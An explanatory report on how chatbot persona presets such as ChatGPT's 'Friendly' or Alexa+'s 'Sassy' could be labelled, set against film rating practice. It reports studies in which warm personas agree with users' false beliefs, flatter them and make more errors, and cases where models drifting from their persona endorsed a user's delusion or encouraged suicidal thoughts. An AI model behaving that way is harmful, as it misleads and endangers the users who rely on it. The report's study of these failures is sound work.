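# Labelling chatbot personas so that users can predict their behavior

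## What persona presets are and what their makers say about them

A persona preset is a ready-made personality or character that a user can select to replace a chatbot's default manner. ChatGPT, OpenAI's general assistant, has a menu with names such as "Friendly" and "Cynical". Amazon's voice assistant Alexa+ has a "Sassy" style, and other services let people talk to a fictional boyfriend or a television character. All of them run on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives, and a single model can reply in almost any manner. Users usually choose a persona based on its name, a picture and a line or two of description. Film boards and game publishers have long labelled products that buyers cannot inspect beforehand, but a film is finished when the board rates it, whereas a persona's replies are generated after the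 user picks it.

### How providers make a persona

The easiest way to give a chatbot a persona is through the system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that the provider gives the model before the user's first message. Small changes in its wording can have unintended effects. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, give the example of an instruction to be supportive, which may also produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

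The other tool is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on selected examples to change how it responds. Unlike a system prompt, which the provider can swap in a moment, fine-tuning alters the model itself. Providers can also combine the two. For "Nerdy", a ChatGPT preset it has since withdrawn, OpenAI wrote a system prompt asking for a playful and wise mentor and also rewarded the model during training for answers in that style, according to its *Where the goblins came from* (2026). OpenAI does not say on its help page which method it uses for the current presets.

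Several other layers act on top of the preset. In ChatGPT, the user can set four "characteristics" (warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, emoji) to more, less or default, which makes 567 combinations with the seven base styles. Custom instructions are standing requests that the user writes once for all chats. Memory holds facts that ChatGPT carries over from one chat to the next, and OpenAI recommends it for recurring context such as a person's role, projects and preferences. A saved preference about tone can conflict with the persona. According to OpenAI, a new personality applies immediately to every chat, including old ones, while edits to custom instructions affect only future conversations. An old chat can therefore combine a new personality with outdated instructions.

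The conversation comes last, and in it the user may ask for something quite different. Two people who both pick "Friendly" may get noticeably different chatbots, and neither will have a list of the reasons.

### Tone presets, companions and user-written characters

Personas differ in who writes them and what they are for. The simplest kind is the tone preset in a general assistant. In October 2026, the radio host Komando's *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* listed a default style and six alternatives in ChatGPT: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. The menu has changed often. OpenAI added Professional, Candid and Quirky in November 2025 and said the options reflected how people already steered the model, according to The Independent's *OpenAI launches ‘Quirky’ new personality for ChatGPT*. In December, it added settings for four characteristics,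 including warmth and enthusiasm, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.

Amazon's persona presets for Alexa+ are Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy. Amazon describes each as a combination of settings on five scales: expressiveness, emotional openness, formality, directness and humor. This is close to a specification, but Amazon publishes only adjectives, not values on the scales.

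A companion is a persona built for an ongoing social, emotional or romantic relationship with the user. Some providers write companions themselves, including Replika and xAI, which has added them to its chatbot Grok. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) quotes Replika's marketing, which describes a companion "always ready to chat when you need an empathetic friend". This describes a relationship more than a style. The companion also sometimes expresses worries of its own. In earlier research that the paper reviews, some users took this as a sign of a balanced relationship, while others felt they had acquired a troubled dependant to look after, which the marketing would not have led them to expect.

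Character.AI users write characters for themselves and others. An author can fill in a name, a tagline, a greeting, a description and a "definition", which holds the backstory and instructions on how the character should talk and act. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) lists the same fields. Lee and Joseph collected about three million characters between July 2024 and January 2025. Only 33% had a description, which can run to 500 characters of text, and only 4% had a definition, which can run to 32,000. They started with authors on the site's front page and sampled outward, so the exact shares may not hold for the whole site. Most authors in the sample supplied little more than a name, a tagline and a greeting, and left the rest to the underlying model. The greeting is meant to instruct the model and advertise the character to other users, not to describe how the character behaves.

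Character.AI is also being sold. In October 2026 the company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had entered bankruptcy proceedings to sell itself under court supervision. On 2 December it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, at just over $32 million, with a court hearing due on 7 and 8 December. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will keep the service running and take over characters and chat histories, but not the accounts of users under 18. The sale matters for labelling because a new owner may one day run the existing characters on a different model. The same prompt can produce different behavior in different model versions, as Karny and colleagues note, so a character's behavior could change even if its text stayed the same.

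### OpenAI's help page as a label

A behavioral label is a statement shown to users about what a persona does, how often and under what conditions. The most developed one in use is OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT's personalities. The page describes Default only as "clear and neutral". Each of the other six has a one-line description and lists headed "What to expect" and "Best for".

| Preset | Description, in brief | From "What to expect" |
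|---|---|---|
| Professional | Polished, precise, formal | Jargon of the user's own field; workplace forms of address in languages that mark formality |
| Friendly | Warm, chatty, lightly witty | Trade-offs and likely outcomes; an occasional clarifying question |
| Candid | Direct and encouraging | Plain mention of risks and gaps, with suggestions; less small talk |
| Quirky | Playful, imaginative | Jokes, metaphors and thought experiments around a real answer |
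| Efficient | Concise, plain | The answer first, then short reasoning; occasional citations |
| Cynical | Sarcastic, dry | A sarcastic remark here and there; irreverence without hostility |

In its "Best for" lists, OpenAI recommends Friendly for decision support and personal reflection, Efficient for technical tasks and checklists, and Candid for gut checks on a plan. It does not say in any of these lists what a preset is poorly suited for.

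Below these, OpenAI prints sample replies to nine prompts (three conversational, three about coding and three factual) in all seven styles. The samples are the most useful part of the page, though many stop after an opening line. A reader will learn more from them than from the adjectives, for example by comparing how Efficient and Cynical answer the question of whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket.

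The samples also show that the adjectives describe the presets only loosely. Professional's answer about a rainy day indoors begins with "Curl up mode is absolutely allowed here", which few readers would expect from a preset described as using formal language. The "clear and neutral" Default calls a coding request a "space romp" and adds a rocket emoji. The choice of preset can also change the content of an answer. When a user whose message has gone unanswered for an hour wonders whether they are overthinking it, Friendly, Professional and Candid all answer that the user probably is, while Efficient replies that nobody can conclude anything without more data.

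OpenAI says on the page that ChatGPT has the same capabilities and follows the same safety rules whichever personality the user picks. It also says that the personality governs how ChatGPT talks to the user and need not carry over into things it writes on request, such as an email, a résumé or code. For example, in the coding samples the style appears in the sentence that introduces the program.

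OpenAI also warns that users' own settings can override the preset. A saved memory that asks for serious and professional responses "may override or reduce" a personality's visible traits, and instructions in the chat can do the same. Komando advises anyone who picks Candid to look through their custom instructions for lines like "be encouraging" and delete them. Product descriptions of this sort rarely include such a warning, but it leaves users to remember what they once told the chatbot and guess how that will interact with the new choice. A separate OpenAI page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, illustrates each of the four settings with one prompt, a request for interview tips, but has no samples that combine settings with a personality.

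The personality page gives much of the information the definition calls for about what a persona does, some about the conditions under which it does it, and almost none about how often. When the page indicates frequency, it usually uses the word "occasional." For example, it describes Friendly as asking an occasional clarifying question. None of Friendly's nine samples contains one, but this doesn't contradict the description, because "occasional" is compatible with nearly any rate.

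This is why a label can be true without being useful. A label is useful to the extent that it has predictive accuracy, meaning that the expectations readers form from it match what the persona then does. For example, the Friendly entry would still be true but have low predictive accuracy if its readers expected a clarifying question in half of all replies about personal decisions and the persona asked one in only 5% of them.

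There is some evidence that people predict poorly even when they know far more than a help page would tell them. Karny and colleagues asked 80 Americans to write their own system prompt for a companion that would give emotional support, and then to rate from 0 to 10 how strongly it would show traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. The researchers compared these ratings with scores that they read from inside a small language model. For each trait they had the model answer questions under prompts that demanded the trait and under prompts that demanded its opposite. They averaged the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) in each condition and subtracted one average from the other. The result, a "persona vector" **b**, marks the direction in which the model represents the trait. With **a** for the activations at the end of a participant's prompt,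 the score is

s = (**a** · **b**) / ‖**b**‖

or how far the prompt pushes the model in that direction. Participants misjudged eleven of the fifteen traits that the researchers could analyze.

The result is only suggestive, because the scores describe the model's state before it has replied. The scores followed the intended levels of empathy and formality well, but they followed hallucination (inventing facts) weakly, explaining only about a third of the variation. It is also unclear whether a person's rating of 8 out of 10 for empathy means the same thing as a rescaled score of 0.8. A test of predictive accuracy would need to compare users' expectations with the chatbot's actual replies. Participants who saw a chart of the scores before chatting trusted their chatbot more, but they revised their prompts no more often than other participants. A label could likewise raise users' confidence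 without changing what they choose.

### Four kinds of claim

Makers can put four quite different kinds of claim into a label, and OpenAI's page is thorough on only one of them.

Claims about tone describe how a reply sounds, such as whether it is formal or casual, terse or chatty, and whether it includes jokes. Nearly everything under "What to expect" is a claim of this kind. A few lines on the characteristics page are specific enough to test. For instance, replies are supposed to keep the same length and completeness when warmth is set to less, and informational answers should contain no emoji when emoji is set to less.

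Content claims describe what material a persona will or will not produce, such as profanity, sex or violence. OpenAI only implies its content limits. If the safety rules are the same for every preset, the content limits are too, but readers have to look elsewhere to learn what they are. Amazon is more explicit about Sassy. It says the style occasionally uses censored profanity, and it makes the style unavailable while its children's mode is on. The company also says that Sassy will not produce explicit sexual content, hate speech, self-harm content or targeted personal attacks, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Alexa+ gets a new adults-only “Sassy” mode*. A single counterexample would refute any of these exclusions, but "targeted personal attacks" first needs a definition, because ConsumerAffairs describes the persona as "roast-heavy".

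A persona's reliability is how often it is right and whether it corrects a user who is wrong. Readers may well mistake OpenAI's sentence about capabilities for a claim about reliability. Komando went further than OpenAI does, telling her audience that the settings "change the tone, not the accuracy". A model can keep all its tools and safety rules and still make more mistakes in one style than in another, and Karny and colleagues cite experiments in which training models to be warmer raised their error rates. OpenAI itself blurs the line between tone and reliability when it describes Candid as the preset that "gives honest feedback", which leaves it unclear whether the other five do too. This matters most for Friendly, which OpenAI recommends for decisions and personal reflection, where an assistant that goes along with a mistaken user can do real damage. The page contains no error rates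 for any preset.

The remaining claims are about how the persona behaves towards the user: whether it flirts, discourages people from leaving, or admits to being a machine. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) distinguishes facts about the system, such as being an AI, from roles it can perform, such as girlfriend or maths tutor. A persona may answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" without contradicting its being an AI, but not to "Are you a human?" A label could therefore state which roles a persona takes on and, separately, whether it tells the truth about its identity when asked. Personas can also assign roles to the user. The 2.1 million Character.AI greetings that Lee and Joseph analyzed often cast the user as less powerful and more feminine than the other figures in the scene.

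OpenAI says little on its page about how the presets behave, only that Friendly should help users make their own decisions and that Cynical teases without being hostile. It doesn't say whether any preset will flirt back or how it responds when a user says goodbye. That gap is perhaps small for a work assistant, but these behaviors are most of what a prospective user of a companion would need to know. Replika markets its companion as an empathetic friend who is always ready to chat.

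## Why a persona's name and description can mislead

A provider can describe a persona in good faith and still mislead the people who pick it. Making a chatbot friendlier may also make it less accurate. Training for one persona can change the others, a conversation can cause a model to stop acting in its persona, and the provider can replace the model while keeping the persona's name. The evidence is much better for some of these causes than for others, and hardly any of it comes from the presets that companies offer.

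### Warmth and accuracy

OpenAI presents its personalities as changes in how ChatGPT communicates. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether a model's manner can change without affecting its answers. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and asked GPT-4o to make each of the 3,667 replies warmer, with more empathy, informality and validation but the same facts. They then fine-tuned Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies.

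The original and warm versions of each model answered questions from four sets. Three sets supplied 500 questions each: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine). Disinfo supplied 125 prompts that test whether a model will promote conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the set. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points after controlling for model and question set.

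The researchers also added statements to the questions, expressing a user's feeling, attitude towards the chatbot or false belief. The gap between warm and original models depended on which kind of statement they added.

| The user's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| With admiration for, or deference to, the model | 5.24 |
| With sadness | 11.9 |
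| With a false belief | 11 |
| With a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The rows come from separate regressions, one of which puts the gap for plain questions at 6.8, so small differences between rows mean little. In the paper's example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathizes and agrees. OpenAI recommends the Friendly persona for personal reflection, and people reflecting on their lives are presumably sad more often than people asking practical questions.

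Standard tests mostly did not reveal the problem. Warm and original models scored about the same on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, except that the warm version of Llama-8b scored 8.6 points lower on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. A provider could therefore run the usual tests on a warm preset, find nothing wrong and tell users in good faith that its capabilities are unchanged.

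The warm models might also have made more errors because their replies were shorter, or because any fine-tuning would have raised errors as much. Average reply length did fall from 877 characters to 734, but adjusting for length only reduced the rise in errors from 7.43 points to 6.99. To test the second explanation, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral "cold" style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below.

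The most relevant result for many presets may come from a smaller experiment. The researchers put the warmth instructions in a system prompt without changing the model itself. Accuracy still fell, but by less, and less consistently across models and question sets. The largest drops, up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, came when the user stated a false belief.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) raise the main objection in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with warm replies and once with the original replies. Training on the original replies hurt performance about as much as training on the warm ones. On TruthfulQA, for example, their Llama model's score fell from 74% to 65% in both cases. They conclude that the main cause is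 the mismatch between the long chats in the training data and the short factual questions in the tests.

This objection is serious for small models but weaker for the larger ones that Ibrahim and colleagues used for their cold control, since those models learned from the same conversations with little or no loss. However, cold rewriting also makes replies more direct, which could help on factual questions, so comparing warm models with cold ones may exaggerate the harm from warmth.

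A second experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that warmth does some harm by itself. They built a training set of 4,803 examples resembling the test tasks and had GPT-4o answer the same prompts in two ways, either always warmly or in a tone suited to the subject. This time, warm training left scores on TruthfulQA and MedQA within two points of the originals. But scores for honesty, which depend on whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, fell in all three models: from 50% to 27%, from 31% to 22% and from 68% to 55%. The models trained on the suited tone scored higher than the warm ones each time, and because the prompts were identical, a mismatch in the prompts cannot explain that gap.

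Prompting models to be warm had inconsistent effects in tests. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply cut its TriviaQA score from 73% to 62%. The same prompt raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detailed instructions helped it to reason, but halved its medical reasoning score. A user who saw the word "warm" on a label could not tell which of these effects to expect.

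Experiments on newer models are scarce. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini several system prompts and then challenged its answers to TruthfulQA questions over several turns. Its accuracy was 81.9% with a prompt that put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no persona prompt and 8.7% with a prompt that told it to agree with the user even at the expense of the facts. The 8.7% result mainly shows that the model follows instructions. The 22-point gap between the other two results is more informative, because it shows how much a prompt can change a current model's reliability even when nobody asks it to agree.

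Naveed and Fain also had about 400 people discuss policy or revise emails with these personas. Participants rated the accurate persona less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the default. People who choose a persona because of a misleading description may therefore use it without realizing they were misled.

The effect also varies between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that agreeable personas made many of 13 small open models more sycophantic, but had no effect or the opposite effect on others. The five models in the *Nature* paper date from 2024, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not test any commercial preset. They also acknowledge that companies may use more sophisticated training, and that users may rarely combine a factual question with an emotional disclosure. Their results are a good reason to suspect that a persona called "Friendly"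 makes more mistakes, particularly with users who are upset or wrong, but they don't establish an error rate that its label could state.

### Training that spreads from one persona to another

A persona that the user never chose can also make a description false. The clearest case is "Nerdy", a ChatGPT preset that OpenAI trained partly by rewarding playful answers. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI examined its verbal habits and found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming, but mentions of these creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4.

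OpenAI then found that Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The playful system prompt explained part of this, but the reward explained more. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin above answers to the same problem that didn't.

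The habit spread beyond the Nerdy persona. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet during training, mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt as in answers with it. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the model produced more answers containing the habit, some of these answers went into the data for later fine-tuning, and the next model learned the habit as ordinary language.

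OpenAI retired the Nerdy preset in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy preset but still mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. OpenAI resorted to an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the mentions.

Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count. A tendency to flatter or to soften bad news could spread between presets in the same way, and a word search would not find it. OpenAI's account is a single case, but it shows that a provider cannot assume one preset's description will stay accurate after the model is trained for another.

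A system prompt does not necessarily cancel what a model has learned in training. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models towards either "Thinking" (logic and consistency) or "Feeling" (personal values and relationships), two poles of the Myers-Briggs personality test. In one task the models chose between machines with uncertain payouts. The original Llama 3.2 3B picked the machine with the shorter track record 74% of the time, and its Feeling version did so 31% of the time. When both were prompted to act as a Thinking type, the figures were 79% and 66%, so the prompt reduced the gap from 43 percentage points to 13. A provider that trains its model towards one temperament and then uses a prompt to offer the opposite one may end up with something in between.

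### Drift during a conversation

Persona drift is a change in a persona's behavior over a long conversation. One proposed cause is that the system prompt, which comes first, makes up a shrinking share of the text the model responds to as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several studies in which models followed their instructions less closely as conversations lengthened, including a 2024 experiment that found significant drift within eight rounds. That experiment had LLaMA-2-70B, now a very old model, talk to itself, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026).

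In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in models' activations. They had three open models answer questions both as the default assistant and as 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. They then computed a direction from the difference in activations, much as Karny and colleagues did for single traits, and called it the "assistant axis". Activations further along this axis indicate that the model is behaving more like the default assistant.

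The researchers then had another model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant end when the user wanted help with coding or writing. They moved well away from it when the user talked through emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed the model about its own nature. All three models showed this pattern, regardless of which of three other models played the user.

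"Drift" may be a slightly misleading word for this movement. The user's latest message predicted fairly well where the next reply would fall on the axis (explaining 53% to 77% of the variation), but it hardly predicted how far the model would move from its previous position. The model seems to respond mostly to what the user has just written. In one conversation, a run of practical questions returned a model to the assistant range after it had been playing a criminal.

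Harmful replies were more common at greater distances from the assistant, although the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). In one simulated conversation, Qwen 3 32B increasingly endorsed a user's belief that they were awakening a conscious AI, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. In another, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within their normal range on the axis cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts designed to provoke them, without lowering overall scores on tests of ability.

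Models change least in conversations about practical questions, but companion chatbots are largely meant for emotional disclosure. If a provider tested a companion only on practical questions, its label could miss changes in behavior that occur when users talk about their feelings.

A newer study, *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested many more models in a very different kind of conversation, a real coding session in which an AI agent had carried out 9,643 steps. The researchers copied the session at up to 12 points and asked each copy a question unrelated to the work, such as which programming language it liked best. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they kept to the usual assistant manner. The researchers compared these scores with scores after meaningless filler text of the same length, so that length alone could not explain a difference.

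In 17 of 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after the real session. A model that said it had no preference after the filler might say it preferred Python after the real session. The change often appeared at the first point measured and then persisted, which again looks more like a response to the content than a slow decay. One short exchange reminding the model of its role restored its usual manner in nearly all the models the researchers tried it on.

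Lu and colleagues saw little drift in coding conversations, but those conversations were short and stayed on task, whereas Ding and colleagues asked personal questions after hours of work. Both teams measured drift from the default assistant, not from a persona the user had selected. For a sarcastic preset or a romantic companion, moving away from the assistant could mean going deeper into character. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, although the demon gave more harmful replies. Distance along their axis therefore cannot show whether a persona still fits its own description.

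### A new model under an old name

The provider can also change the model itself. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users so much that OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week. During that time, any earlier description of ChatGPT's manner was wrong, although nothing on the user's screen had to change.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company disrupted its users' relationships with AI companions. In four of them, the company changed the underlying model while the companion stayed available. One was the GPT-4o update. Another was Character.AI's introduction of a model called PipSqueak 2, after which users complained that characters had become repetitive and no longer matched their earlier personalities. Four is probably a considerable undercount, because Do and colleagues included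 such changes only if there was a documented negative reaction from users, so they would have missed any that users did not notice or mind.

Outsiders have little chance of knowing when the model behind a persona changes. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documentation of nine AI providers, seven of which run both a consumer chatbot and a developer service. None of the seven discloses which dated version of a model its chatbot is using. A model's name can also stay the same while the model changes. For nineteen months, DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in its developer service while ten successive releases ran under it. DeepSeek recorded these changes in its release notes, but few people who chat with a character built on such a service will read them.

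Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, shows what this looks like from the user's side. Twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations, through their ordinary consumer interfaces, to score the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions and 15 possible reforms. Three of the services changed during the month:

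- Mistral's chatbot moved to a new system on 27 September, which at first showed mainly as a renamed menu option. Its average comment on a presidential action grew from 31 characters to 90, and its stated confidence fell from 4.1 to 2.9 on a five-point scale.
- Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer comments and rated the reforms as less contested on six days. The only other sign was a different answer when Vasilyev asked for the date at which its knowledge ended.
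- Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five days. It gave 8% to 14% of the actions a score of zero, depending on the effort setting, compared with 2.5% or less at other times.

Mistral documented its change, but Vasilyev inferred the other two from the outputs, and their causes are unknown. The questions were about politics, and none of the chatbots had a persona. Still, a label for a persona like Candid would have to describe these same qualities: how long its answers are, how confident it sounds and how readily it commits to a view.

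A preset modifies a model's default personality, so its behavior may well change when the default does, even if the provider leaves the preset's instructions alone. Some providers' defaults change more than others'. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared the default personalities of successive models on 40 traits and recorded the largest difference within each model family. The average was 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for both Gemini and Anthropic's models.

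Users do notice some changes in a persona's behavior. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many complained that the new model lacked the rapport they had with the old one, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users and later promised a version with a personality closer to GPT-4o's. People in a Reddit community for AI relationships also report personality changes when no new version has appeared, according to *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025). They could be seeing an unannounced update, drift within a conversation or ordinary variation between replies, but they can't tell which.

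### When a short description may be enough

Not every preset needs a long label. Some may change only style, and a one-line description could tell users all they need to know about those. The cold models of Ibrahim and colleagues support this view because they wrote very differently from the originals but were about as accurate or better. Their style was close to what OpenAI promises for Efficient. Shi and colleagues found that a prompt asking for warmth only in response to emotional content left GPT-4o-mini's mathematics score within about one point of its baseline. A setting that only removes emoji is even less likely to cause errors.

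Liu and colleagues' Thinking and Feeling models performed almost exactly like the originals on tests of knowledge and reasoning, with 22 of 24 scores moving by less than 1.2 points, but they made very different judgments. When interpreting indirect answers to questions, one model's Thinking version called 3% of them unclear, while its Feeling version called 72% unclear. When asked to recommend a film, the Thinking version requested more information 6% of the time and the Feeling version 75%. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar split for personality prompts, which moved scores on safety tests by 20 to 40 points while leaving raw capability largely intact. These were strong interventions, and commercial presets may well be milder, but the results show that equal scores on capability tests are not enough to establish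 that a preset changes only style.

A provider could get better evidence by giving the same questions to the same model with and without the preset. The questions would need to include some from users who are sad or who state a false belief, and some requests for advice, where a preset might change the recommendation without introducing a factual error. The provider would also need to say in advance how large a difference it would tolerate, because a test that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. If Efficient's error rate stayed within two points of the default and Friendly's was seven points higher, Efficient could keep its one-line description, but Friendly's description would need to mention the errors.

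## How film ratings are made by a panel that watches the whole work

Film raters avoid most of these problems because a finished film is the same for everyone who watches it. In the United States, a panel of parents watches each film to the end and gives it an age rating, a single category for the age from which a product is considered suitable. The panel also adds a content descriptor, a short phrase naming the kind of content behind the rating. Even so, violence in films with the same rating has increased a great deal over the years.

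### From submission to appeal

The Classification and Rating Administration (CARA) has rated American films since 1968. It is a division of the Motion Picture Association, the trade body of the large studios, and is funded by the fees that producers and distributors pay for ratings. Its categories are G (all ages), PG (parental guidance suggested), PG-13 (parents strongly cautioned about children under 13), R (under-17s need an adult with them) and NC-17 (no one 17 or under). Only the association's members have to submit their films, but most cinemas prefer to show rated films.

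The Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020) require every rater to be a parent with no other tie to the entertainment industry. New raters must have a child aged 5 to 15, and they serve for up to seven years. The Classification and Rating Administration names only its chair and senior raters, so that nobody can pressure the others. The board has eight to 13 raters at a time, according to Deseret News (2025).

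At least five raters must watch a film, NBC Los Angeles reports. Each submits a preliminary ballot before a senior rater opens the discussion. They then fill in final ballots, giving a rating and the content they think requires it. A simple majority decides the rating, according to CARA's *Frequently asked questions*.

The raters choose the rating that they believe most American parents would give the film. They do not vote on whether it would harm children or whether they would show it to their own. Some fixed rules narrow the choice. For example, a film that uses a "harsher sexually-derived" swear word once must be rated at least PG-13, and a second use requires an R unless two-thirds of the raters think most parents would accept a PG-13.

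The chair or a senior rater then works out the descriptor from the ballots. It covers only content strong enough to earn the film its rating, so a parent who reads it as a full list of contents will be misled. A film rated R for "sexual content", for example, may also contain violence at the PG-13 level. In late 2025 the association published an online guide explaining the common descriptors, including the difference between "brief" and "mild" language.

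A distributor who dislikes the rating can edit the film and resubmit it, or appeal. The appeals board, drawn mainly from studios and cinema companies, watches the film, hears both sides and votes in secret. The board can overturn the rating only if two-thirds of those voting find it "clearly erroneous". CARA (2017) reported that it rates 800 to 900 films a year and usually receives fewer than a dozen appeals. According to CARA, the board overturned the R rating of *Asteroid City* in 2023 and upheld that of *The 4:30 Movie* in 2024.

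Only a film's producer or distributor can appeal its rating, and only for a less restrictive one. Parents who think a rating is too soft cannot appeal, though this is a more common complaint among parents than that a rating is too harsh. The Motion Picture Association's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings* (2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,502 parents, 220 of whom had recently seen a film they considered wrongly rated. Of those 220, 72% thought a rating too soft and 12% thought one too harsh.

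### Rising content within the same rating

In 2004, Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota of the Harvard School of Public Health published a study of 1,906 films released between 1992 and 2003. They compared the films' ratings with descriptions of their content from two independent services, Kids-in-Mind and Screen It!. The Harvard Gazette's *Study finds 'ratings creep'* (2004) reports that violence had increased in films rated PG and PG-13, sexual content in PG, PG-13 and R, and profanity in PG-13 and R. *The Santa Clause*, a PG film from 1994, had less sex and violence than its G-rated sequel of 2002. The finding depends on the two services having kept their standards steady.

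About 93% of the films showed tobacco, alcohol or drugs, but CARA mentioned alcohol or drugs in its descriptors for only 18%. Much of that gap is probably due to the rule that descriptors omit weaker content.

*The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System* covers a longer period, with 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006. Its researchers coded how explicit the sex and violence were and found that standards had loosened only for violence. This conflicts with Thompson and Yokota's result for sex, perhaps because their study covered a much broader set of films.

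Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used a simpler measure. They divided half of each year's 30 top-grossing films into five-minute segments and counted the segments in which a character shoots someone. *G.I. Joe: Retaliation* had such a scene in nine of its 22 segments. The Columbian reports that the rate in PG-13 films rose from 1 an hour in 1985 to 2.63 in 2015. Bushman, Jamieson and colleagues found that when the PG-13 category was new, its films had about as much gun violence as those rated G and PG. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies Continues to Climb Past R-Rated Films* (2017) reports that PG-13 films had more gun violence than R-rated films by 2012 and still did in 2015.

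These counts leave out blood and realism, which the raters weigh heavily. Under the rules, violence in a PG-13 film is generally not "both realistic and extreme or persistent", so a long, bloodless battle between superheroes is allowed. CARA's director defended comic-book violence as less realistic. The raters may therefore have kept much the same criteria throughout while studios made more films to fit them. Either way, a parent could not tell from a PG-13 rating how much shooting to expect.

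The categories still separate films by other kinds of content. *Rating for Parents* (2019) counted offensive words in film scripts. The most frequent in PG-13 scripts was "hell", at 0.047% of all words, while in R-rated scripts it was the F-word, at 0.146%. Newer work on drift is scarce. The Computational Social Science Lab at the University of Pennsylvania describes a study of dialogue from 166,534 films released between 1970 and 2020. Talk of killing and murder became more common, but this is a trend across all films, not within any one rating.

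### Whether parents' changing views explain the rise

Esensten reports in *HSPH Finds Movies More Violent* that Jack Valenti, who created the rating system, called Thompson and Yokota's study "deeply flawed" because it assumed that society had stood still. CARA promises to reflect what parents currently think, so if parents come to accept more violence, a panel that keeps to its old limits is failing at its task.

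This is a fair reply, but a rating that matches current opinion can still lead anyone with outdated expectations to predict a film's content wrongly. Thompson pointed out that parents who judge a PG-13 film by those of a decade earlier are "in for some surprises".

The reply also holds only if parents have become more accepting, and the association's own surveys give little evidence of that in recent years. The table compares the 2025 results with those of the 2022 edition of *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings*, which had 1,500 respondents.

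| Type of content | Inappropriate for PG-13, 2022 | Inappropriate for PG-13, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 58% | 65% |
| Gun violence | 56% | 63% |
| Realistic violence | 50% | 53% |
| War or battle violence | 38% | 40% |
| Action or fantasy violence | 35% | 35% |

In both years, most parents thought gun violence did not belong in a PG-13 film, and the majority grew. But they minded fantasy violence much less, which supports the director's point about comic-book heroes. The comparison with the film counts is loose because those counts end in 2015.

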